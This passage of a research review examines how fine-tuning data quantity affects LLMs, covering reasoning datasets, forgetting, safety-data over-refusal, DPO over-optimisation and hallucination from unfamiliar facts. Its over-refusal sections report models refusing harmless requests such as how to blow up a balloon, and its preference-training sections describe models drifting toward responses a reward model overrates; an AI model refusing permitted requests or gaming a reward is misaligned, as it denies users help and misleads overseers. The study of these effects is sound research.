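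They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples and compared the result with that of fine-tuning on two much larger datasets. AIME is a difficult American school competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 somewhat easier competition problems.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
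| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

Two side experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest why so few examples worked. The first kept 500 problems fixed and varied the quality of the solutions. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the worst. The second compared sets of 500 easy, medium and hard problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on the hard set scored 51.5% on AIME, about 16 points above the one trained on the easy set. The hard problems came from past AIME exams, so they also closely resembled the test.

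*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), from the team that made OpenThoughts-114k, provides the best evidence that more data keeps helping. It reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team then scaled up the best recipe. Scores rose as the dataset grew from 316 examples to 31,600, and the final set, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million. Training on it raised the model's average on twelve tests from 24.0% to 55.3%, and its score on AIME 2025 from 8.0% to 53.3%. Training the same model on LIMO or a version of s1 produced lower scores on tests in mathematics, coding and science. Niklas Muennighoff, s1's first author, also co-wrote *OpenThoughts*.

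Size was only part of the reason. The team's four successive datasets grew from 17,000 examples to 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million, while AIME 2024 scores rose from 14.3% to 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0%. The last step added only a fifth more data, so most of that gain presumably came from a better recipe. A rival dataset of 1.4 million examples raised the same 7B model's average across twelve tests to only 42.1%.

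The experiments at a fixed size of 31,600 examples support the same conclusion. Average scores differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of coding questions. Taking questions from two good sources gave 41.3%, while taking the same number from sixteen sources gave 36.4%. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues also compared 31,600 randomly chosen answers with the full set of 63,200. The average went from 41.6% to 41.9%, well within the margin of error. Doubling the data once can therefore produce no measurable gain, even in a project where scores rise steadily overall as data is added.

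The 1.2 million examples cover about 75,000 questions, or fewer if some repeat. The team sampled 16 answers to each question from a stronger model, because this worked about as well as collecting more questions. Much of the growth therefore came from showing the model many ways to solve the same problem.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ye and colleagues compared 817 of their own examples with larger datasets that others had built differently. Their results show that a good small set can beat a worse large one. They didn't test whether enlarging their own set to 8,000 or 80,000 examples of the same quality would have helped. Guha and colleagues did test what happens when a good set grows.

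The starting model also matters a lot. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples, and it scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. They attribute the gap to the better mathematical and coding data in Qwen2.5's pretraining. A model with 32 billion parameters may also need fewer demonstrations than one with 7 billion. Both projects started from "Instruct" models, which Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned to act as assistants. The 817 examples came on top of that earlier training, so they can't be the total that a base model needs.

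Finally, the tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. A model that scores 94.8% on MATH500 can gain at most 5.2 more points there, whereas the model trained on 1.2 million examples still failed nearly half the problems on AIME 2025. OpenThoughts3 also covers coding and science, while LIMO covers only mathematics. Even so, training on LIMO raised the score on GPQA, a science test, from 48.0% to 66.7%, so some of the gains extended beyond mathematics.

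*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) later cast doubt on how much careful curation had contributed. It compared LIMO with OpenThoughts data, which the researchers had labelled "low quality", by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each. Across four test conditions, the model's average score on four benchmarks was 67.8% to 68.8% after training on OpenThoughts and 53.9% to 61.6% after training on LIMO. This reverses the ranking that Ye and colleagues found. The two AIME exams in the average have only 30 questions each, but the model trained on OpenThoughts was also clearly ahead on GPQA.

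### General instructions up to a million

Mathematics might be a special case, so it helps to look at everyday requests too. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, built SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million varied instructions. They gave a language model a web page and had it describe a likely reader and what that reader might want, then write the reader's request. For example, a page about thyroid tests led to a question from an imagined medical researcher about how to design a better test.

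Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on random subsets of 100,000 instructions, then 200,000 and so on up to the full million. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares responses to open-ended prompts, scores rose throughout, from 15.6 with 100,000 instructions to about 19 with a million. Accuracy on GSM8K rose more, from 58.3% to 70.5%.

This is awkward for the small-set view, because a thousand good examples are supposed to be nearly enough on tests like AlpacaEval. Still, ten times as much data added only about 3.5 points, on a test with a standard error of a little over one point. Zhu and colleagues then trained the million-instruction model with DPO on preference pairs for 100,000 prompts, and its win rate rose from 19.2% to 33.8%. A developer with a limited budget would have gained much more from preference pairs than from the last few hundred thousand instructions.

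The content of the data also mattered. A model fine-tuned on GenQA's 10 million machine-written examples had a win rate of only 7.1%. Zhu and colleagues built a version of their 100,000-instruction set without web pages on mathematics and code. The AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 15.6 to 15.5, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.3%, so testing on AlpacaEval alone would have made the mathematical examples look useless.

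### Forgetting when the set is small

Another argument for larger sets is that they do less damage. A model that goes over a small set many times may memorise its quirks and forget some of what it learned in pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) studied this forgetting in models adapted to new subject areas, and found that including 1% pretraining data in the training mixture was enough to prevent it. The models were trained on plain text from each area, so the exact figure may not apply to assistant data.

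In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in instruction tuning. They trained Qwen3 base models for ten passes on 21,503 examples, 1% of Olmo 3's instruction data. For models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary SFT greatly improved instruction-following but left each model worse than its base model on six or seven of eight tests. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 56.2% to 77.1%, while its MATH score fell from 48.5% to 38.7%.

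Ten passes is a lot, and their other runs suggest that the repetition did much of the harm. These are scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model after ordinary SFT:

| Test | 21,503 examples, 10 passes | 215,027 examples, 2 passes | 215,027 examples, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 80.8 |
| MATH | 22.1 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 71.4 | 81.3 | 75.5 |
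| TriviaQA (facts) | 60.9 | 63.7 | 59.2 |

The model that made two passes over the larger set saw twice as many examples in total as the model with the small set, yet it did better on every test. Further passes over the larger set made it better at following instructions but worse at everything else. A large set may therefore help because a developer can train for long enough without repeating it much. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that fresh examples worked better than repeated ones, though they measured validation loss.

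Daras and colleagues propose a way to get some of this benefit without more data. Their method, Ambient SFT, adds a second term to the usual loss for each token:

$$-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{(T)}_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p^{(T)}_{\theta}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second, weighted by λ, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen base model. Before comparing them, the method flattens both sets of probabilities with a temperature T, which makes likely and unlikely tokens more equal. The model's probabilities then only have to roughly match the base model's, so it can still learn a new way of answering. At a very high T, the second term vanishes and only ordinary SFT remains.

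With this term, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53.5% on MATH, above both the base model and ordinary SFT. Its IFEval score was 71.7%, about five points lower than with ordinary SFT. So a gentler training method can meet some of the apparent need for more data. But even two million examples evidently don't protect a model from forgetting. For the Olmo model, the average relative gain over ordinary SFT was 15.4% with 1% of the data, 3.4% with 10% and 8.6% with all of it.

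### What developers of open models use

Developers who publish their methods have mostly chosen large sets. The figures below cover general assistants and models built for reasoning.

| Model or dataset | Training examples | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, instruction data | 2,150,273 | Daras and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, reasoning data | about 2.2 million | Daras and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | Guha and colleagues |
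| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | Guha and colleagues |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 3.9 million, with reinforcement learning as well | Guha and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | more than 10 million | Zhu and colleagues |

Meta stopped at 27,540 SFT examples for Llama 2, so its practice seems to have changed a great deal, although the Llama 3 figure may include preference data. Guha and colleagues went up to 1.2 million examples because steady improvement from 316 to 31,600 examples suggested that a larger set would do better still. Zhu and colleagues thought their curve left room for improvement beyond a million instructions.

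Developers' use of large datasets is weaker evidence than an experiment. A developer that wants one model to do well at mathematics, coding, conversation and much else needs examples of each, and Olmo 3's instruction data combines 21 sources. A set of two million examples could therefore cover many skills that each need a hundred thousand or fewer. Language models also write much of this data cheaply, so developers have little reason to find out how much of it they could do without. Developers have trained good models on large sets, but that doesn't establish that a careful selection from the same data would have done worse.

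### Skill or alignment?

Defenders of small sets can fairly reply that the gains from more data are largely in mathematics, coding and science. None of the scaling experiments above measured refusals of harmful requests or honesty under pressure, and a developer learns little about either from a model's AIME score. On this view, large datasets teach academic and technical skills late in training and merely share a training method with alignment. Even Raghavendra and colleagues, who criticize the small-set view, found that formatting settles within about 100 examples, which supports it.

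The reply works well against the reasoning datasets but less well against the results on following instructions, which almost any definition of alignment includes. IFEval scores rose with up to 15,000 examples in experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, and AlpacaEval scores rose with up to a million in those by Zhu and colleagues. More data has sometimes improved direct measures of misbehaviour too, as when Anthropic enlarged its set of synthetic documents.

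Skill and alignment also overlap in practice. The model that Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on the LIMA examples got 85% of grade-school problems wrong, yet GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the style of its answers. A user who trusted those answers would have been misled, whatever the cause. If alignment includes not misleading people, then a model that has learned to sound helpful but not yet to answer correctly is only partly aligned, and more training on the task is at least part of the solution.

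Olmo 3's data offers a small clue about what a base model still has to learn. Daras and colleagues checked how well a base model already predicted the responses from each of the 21 sources. It predicted the mathematics and code well but did poorly on sources including WildChat, which consists of real conversations with chatbots, and CoCoNot, which teaches models when not to comply with a request. One would expect the opposite if the model lacked the skills but already knew how to respond to users. The poor predictions could partly reflect unfamiliar wording, however, and they don't show how many such examples a model needs.

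## The case that more data can make a model worse

Extra data wastes effort when performance has plateaued, but it can also leave a model worse than it was with less data. Researchers have found that models can refuse more harmless requests after extra safety training, write worse summaries after extra preference training, and get familiar facts wrong after learning new ones. In each case, something else changed along with the amount of data, such as the make-up of the dataset or the length of training, so the amount of data may not be what caused the decline.

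### Over-refusal

A model trained only to be helpful will help with almost anything. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The resulting model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the training data. They made these by having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset as instructions and write a safe response to each, usually a refusal.

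Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower by 500 to 1,000, which was still less than 5% of the training set. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, however many were added. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

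Adding 2,000 safety examples enlarged the training set by only a tenth, from 20,000 examples to 22,000, but it raised the share of safety examples from zero to 9%. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the set contained too few examples like those in XSTest, where a request sounds dangerous but deserves an answer. Without them, a model can fit the safety examples with a crude rule, such as refusing anything that mentions shooting or killing.

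Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B. These are their results when they drew the safety examples at random, averaged over ten draws:

| Safety examples added to 20,000 general ones | Harm score (0–4) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% |
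| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% |

Going from 500 safety examples to 1,000 cut successful attacks by less than two percentage points, while over-refusal on XSTest rose noticeably as the safety sets grew. Since each added example prevents fewer attacks and over-refusal keeps rising, adding more examples eventually does more harm than good.

Pham and colleagues took their examples from the dataset Bianchi and colleagues built, and found that some of its responses refuse harmless instructions. For example, when one instruction asks for research into the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, the response begins with "No" and explains that robbery is a serious crime. Some of the over-refusal may therefore come from examples that teach it directly.

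*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger rise. The researchers sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request as role play or a hypothetical question. They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and safe responses. They then trained the model on either the hardest half or a random half of these, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses.

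| Training data | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks (two tests) | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| About 1,200 ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| About 1,200 jailbreaks | 2–3% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| The same jailbreaks plus as many harmless look-alikes | 5–8% | 30–51% | 14–17% |

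Training on ordinary harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so most of the rise in over-refusal came from the jailbreak examples, not from further training itself. The look-alikes in the last row used the same role-play framing to make an innocent request, and the model was trained on answers to them. That row and the one above used the same jailbreaks in the same order, so they differ only in the added data. Doubling the dataset with look-alikes undid between 49% and 86% of the rise, but a few more jailbreaks succeeded.

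The remaining damage varies with the model and the test. On one test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture with randomly chosen jailbreaks refused 30.0% of harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks, about the same as the 30.5% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. On the other test, the rates were 39.8% and 24.2%. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse, still refusing 52% to 72% after mixing. Gupta and colleagues suggest that telling a real jailbreak from a harmless prompt that resembles one takes some capacity, which the smaller model may lack.

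### The mixture or the total?

The clearest evidence comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. Its last stage of training combined refusals of harmful requests, helpful answers to harmless ones, and general instruction data. The team increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, and generated 1,539 refusal examples from them, but kept the same number of general examples. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

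They made two more versions to repair this:

| Version | Refusal examples | Helpful examples | General examples | General share | Over-refusal | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 17 of 34 | 16 of 16 |
| 3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 48.7% | 8 of 34 | 14 of 16 |
| 4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 4 of 34 | 15 of 16 |

Version 3 kept every refusal from version 2's training data and added 1,500 examples, yet it halved over-refusal. This suggests that the total amount of data had not caused the problem. Version 3 still turned away some people who wanted to help a friend in a crisis, so for version 4 the team added more examples of good answers to such requests.

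Another rough check is to compare the first version with version 3. If the first version's 200 general examples were about 49% of the mix, the whole set had about 400 examples. Its over-refusal rate must have been a little above 25%, since it nearly doubled to 50%. Version 3 had about the same share of general examples, roughly eight times as much data, and an over-refusal rate of 23.5%. Other ingredients changed too, but this comparison shows no sign that size alone did harm.

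In a controlled follow-up experiment, Menezes and colleagues kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and trained six models, with general data making up 10% to 60% of the training set. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. That rise amounts to two prompts out of 34, and each point comes from a single training run, so it may well be noise. Because only the general data grew, the dataset more than doubled in size between the first model and the last. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the share of general data from that of the number of general examples, but either way, adding data reduced over-refusal.

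The test sets used during development were tiny. The team later tested version 4 on larger sets, and it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. A balanced mixture of about 3,500 examples can therefore make even a small model cautious without making it refuse everything that sounds risky.

The wording of refusals matters as well as their number. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed only the safety responses, keeping the same 256 safety prompts and 1,024 general examples. A typical safety response opens with a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim moved or removed these parts and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version.

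| Safety responses in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless OKTest prompts answered | Harmful requests carried out (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 60% | 54% | 2%, 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 80% | 72% | 4%, 5% |

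With the stock phrase first, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, but with reasons only, it gave instructions. Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening phrase becomes attached to surface features of the prompt, such as the words "blow up", whereas a reason relates to what the user wants. They found the same trend with larger safety sets. However, leaving out the stock phrase raised compliance with harmful requests by a few points on one of the tests.

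These experiments suggest that over-refusal depends on what the safety data contains rather than how much of it there is. Over-refusal rose when developers added one kind of example and neglected the others, and fell when they added harmless examples or rewrote the refusals. Adding safety data without checking its contents is still risky. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that randomly chosen safety data sometimes made models less safe.

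### Over-optimisation in preference training

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it is an imperfect guide to what people want. If training pushes a language model hard enough towards high reward, the language model starts to favour responses that the reward model scores too highly, and the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

To study this without paying for endless human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one reward model stand in for people. They used its judgements to train a second reward model, optimised a language model against the second one, and watched what happened to the first one's score. For reinforcement learning, the score followed a curve of the form

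$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. When both are positive, quality rises at first, reaches its peak at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and then declines. The horizontal axis is distance from the starting model and not the number of examples. That distinction becomes important when the same curve appears in studies of preference data.

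Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions, and tried seven values of β for each method, from weak constraints on the model's movement to strong ones. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with those in the dataset.

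Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of one pass over the data, or about 23,000 pairs. The smallest model showed signs of decline almost immediately. The same rise and fall appeared with Gemma 2 2B on a different preference dataset, so it isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries.

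The loss functions don't directly account for responses outside the pair being compared, which helps to explain the decline. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One annotator preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model does too. The trained model can do this by giving A and B a probability of one half each, or by giving both almost none and C nearly all of it. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability can shift to many unrated responses like C.

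Rafailov and colleagues checked this in a toy model with a single preference pair. All three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. In the language models, too, the probability of the preferred responses tended to fall during training. Summaries improved during some of this fall, which became harmful only when it continued too long.

For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses, both measured during training, had little connection with the win rate. Menezes and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an earlier Manacá model. DPO training brought the model's accuracy on the preference pairs to nearly 100%, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. A developer who watches only the training curves could miss a drop in win rate or a failure to refuse harmful requests.

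### Why the early peak is partly an effect of training length

Each run was a single pass through the data, so a model that had seen more pairs had also gone through more updates and moved further from its starting point. The results therefore don't establish that 92,000 preference pairs are worse than 23,000. Separating these effects would require training models on different numbers of pairs while holding the number of updates and the distance moved fixed. Rafailov and colleagues didn't do this, because they were studying how training unfolds rather than how much data to collect.

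The results suggest that the training method caused much of the decline. All the runs used the same pairs, yet the early decline was typical of runs with a weak constraint. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. If the later pairs had themselves been harmful, changing the loss function should not have made so much difference.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, supports the same conclusion. The researchers increased it gradually over the first 150 updates. The best results came after a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates of 128 pairs each. This was around the time the learning rate reached its full value, so most of the full-sized updates came afterwards. A lower learning rate might have made performance peak later in the data, but the researchers did not test this. They also saved only a few versions of each model,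 so the timing of the peak is approximate.

Meta (for Llama 2's reward models) and Zhu and colleagues both benefited from much larger preference sets, so preference data is unlikely to become generally harmful after 23,000 pairs. Neither result rules out over-optimisation, since the developers may have avoided it by stopping at a good point or using a suitable constraint.

The distinction may not help much, though, if a developer follows a fixed recipe. If the recipe makes one pass over all the available data with a weak constraint, adding more pairs will produce a worse model, even though the fault lies in the recipe.

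### Examples that teach unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning on facts that the model did not learn in pretraining can cause a third kind of damage. If the model never learned where a town is and fine-tuning rewards it for naming the right county, it may learn to name a county whether or not it has learned the answer. Several researchers had suggested that such examples encourage hallucination, meaning confident false statements.

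Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first had to find out what the model knew. For every question they used ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples from each. They sorted the facts into four groups:

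- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was always right.
- **Maybe known:** it was right with some prompts but not others.
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but some of the random samples were.
- **Unknown:** the model never produced the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. Accuracy on new questions fell as the share of unknown facts rose. This might only have been because the datasets with more unknown facts had fewer useful examples, so they also trained on each dataset with the unknown facts removed. Comparing the two results is a direct test of adding data, since the full dataset is the smaller one plus the unknown facts.

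The result depended on when training stopped. Performance on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, and at that point adding the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole dataset, the larger set produced a clearly worse model, and the gap grew with the number of unknown facts.

The researchers also trained models on one group of facts at a time, again with datasets of equal size:

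| Facts in training | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model trained on unknown facts got worse even at questions it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on them fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes over the data. The best training facts were those the model had answered correctly only some of the time, so keeping only the facts it answered most reliably would have removed some of the most useful examples.

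Early stopping worked because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown facts. In a dataset split evenly between the two, fitting every unknown fact should lower accuracy by half of 8.3, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, which is also 4.2 points. This isn't an independent prediction, because the regression includes data from such runs, but it does check how well the regression describes them.

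The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, fitting unknown facts about where places are could reduce accuracy on questions about who founded a company. This effect was smaller (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). It is consistent with the model learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, as well as some wrong associations.

Later work supports parts of this explanation. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes new facts as hard for models to learn in fine-tuning and to use afterwards. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews experiments in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also describes evidence that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in its training data.

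If so, developers could use this habit by training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a dataset that was half unknown facts, replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all the questions, about 36% of its responses were correct, 22% were wrong, and the rest were "I don't know". When the model was trained on the original answers, 43% were correct and 57% were wrong. The new labels prevented many false statements but also some correct answers, a trade-off much like the one between safety and over-refusal. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%.

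The experiments covered a single model and questions with very short answers, without the other tasks that normally appear in instruction data. The effect may be weaker when a model trains on a broad dataset for only two or three passes, because it would have less chance to memorise unknown facts. New facts in fine-tuning data are a risk, but they don't always do measurable harm. In *Reformatted Alignment*, knowledge scores rose even though the data included new facts from the web. But Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on responses written with retrieved documents made a model less factual.

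### Which reversals survive the remedies

The damage from unfamiliar facts is the easiest to prevent, at least in the conditions researchers have tested. Stopping training early nearly eliminated it, as did removing the unknown facts. Both remedies are harder to use at full scale. A broad dataset contains many tasks, and the best stopping point for one may be too early for another. Sorting the facts took Gekhman and colleagues 170 model responses per example, more than 15 million in total, and a long answer may contain dozens of facts to check. Something similar is evidently possible, since Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining.

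Early stopping also limits over-optimisation in preference training, but the developer needs an outside measure of quality to know when to stop, and most of the preference pairs may go unused. A stronger constraint or a different loss function could allow training to use more of them. Filtering the data is less promising if the main problem is how far the model moves from its starting point. The largest model that Rafailov and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less prone to decline than the smallest. That is encouraging for today's much larger models, but the study doesn't show how they would behave.

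Over-refusal is harder to prevent by stopping training early. Bianchi and colleagues chose the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, but the one trained with 2,000 safety examples still refused too much. Their held-out examples came from the same mixture as the training data, so a model that followed the crude rule could score well on both. Filtering out bad refusals may help, but it wouldn't have solved the problem for Gupta and colleagues, whose jailbreak prompts were harmful and needed a safe response.

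The most effective remedy for over-refusal is a better data mix, which here meant adding data. This cut Manacá's over-refusal rate to about 9%, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama still refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Of the three reversals, over-refusal most clearly persists after its remedy, particularly in small models. Even so, none of these experiments produced a worse model by enlarging every part of a balanced dataset while keeping the training method sound.

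## Whether the curve stops rising or only slows

A developer whose gains from added data keep shrinking needs to know whether those gains are about to stop. Another hundred thousand examples would be wasted if the score is just below a ceiling, but may still be worth the money if the curve is only slowing. Researchers have fitted both kinds of curve to fine-tuning results, and the two formulas give very different forecasts.

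### The two formulas

Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, argue for a ceiling. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They made one pass over each of three public datasets, saved the model at several points along the way, and had GPT-4o compare its responses with the target responses in the dataset. These are the average win rates over three random seeds:

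| Share of the data seen | HH Golden (85,074 examples) | UltraFeedback (122,270) | OpenAssistant (28,334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 78.7% | 17.1% | 15.2% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 23.7% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 83.2% | 27.5% | 21.7% |
| 100% | 82.7% | 26.9% | 24.7% |

They describe all three columns with an exponential plateau:

$$R(x) = r - (r - a)e^{-bx}$$

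Here x is the percentage of the dataset seen, R(x) is the win rate, a is the win rate before training, r is the ceiling, and b sets how fast the win rate approaches the ceiling. Each additional percent of the data closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the win rate and the ceiling. With the published values of b, the win rate is halfway from a to r after about 2,000 examples of HH Golden, 15,400 of UltraFeedback and 9,800 of OpenAssistant.

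The formula suits HH Golden, where the first tenth of the data brought nearly all the improvement, but not OpenAssistant, where the win rate still rose three points over the last quarter of the data. In all three fits, r equals the highest win rate that Khera and colleagues observed. The formula therefore leaves no room for a better score with more data, which makes the ceiling closer to an assumption than a finding. For OpenAssistant, the published curve gives 22.5% at the full dataset, below the 24.7% that the model had already reached.

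Khera and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Neither case showed the later decline that Rafailov and colleagues found with DPO. KTO did not significantly improve five other models, including Pythia 6.9B and Vicuna 7B. Khera and colleagues suspect that these models had already been trained on similar data.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which trained a separate model for each dataset size and mostly scored it against answer keys, fits a power law instead:

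$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

D is the number of examples, P is the score, a is the score that the formula gives for a single example, and b sets how slowly the score grows. (The letters a and b mean something different from before.) Ten times the data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). For mathematics, b is 7.66, so the factor is 10^0.131, or about 1.35. These are the values for Llama 3 8B:

| Training data | a | b | Effect of ten times the data |
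|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.47 | 7.66 | score × 1.35 |
| SubQA (multi-step questions) | 11.54 | 7.77 | score × 1.34 |
| Conifer (instructions with many constraints) | 31.06 | 11.90 | score × 1.21 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 30.94 | 21.12 | score × 1.12 |
| StarCoder Self-Align (coding) | 27.14 | 23.43 | score × 1.10 |

On these curves, going from 750 mathematics problems to 7,500 raises the score from about 46% to 62%. Going from 1,500 Dolly examples to 15,000 raises it from about 44% to 49%, which many developers would call a plateau. Coding has the flattest curve of the five, so slow growth isn't limited to data used to teach style.

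The power law can't hold forever either. Each added example raises the score by less than the one before, but each tenfold increase in data raises it by more than the last. The gain is about 12 points from 75 to 750 mathematics problems and 16 points from 750 to 7,500. The formula passes 100% at around 280,000 problems, which no real score can do, so the power law describes at most the part of the curve before that point.

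The two results need not conflict, because one comes from preference training with a judge model and the other comes from SFT, measured mostly on tests with right answers.

### Why either shape could arise

An illustration shows how a plateau could come about. Suppose that a pool of examples teaches K equally common lessons, that each example teaches one of them, and that a model learns a lesson the first time it sees it. After N random examples, the model has covered about

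$$K\left(1 - e^{-N/K}\right)$$

lessons. With K = 1,000, that is 632 lessons after 1,000 examples, 950 after 3,000 and nearly all of them after 10,000. The last 7,000 examples teach about 50 lessons between them, because most of what they contain is repetition. This is the same shape as the curve for KTO, with the number of lessons deciding how soon it levels off.

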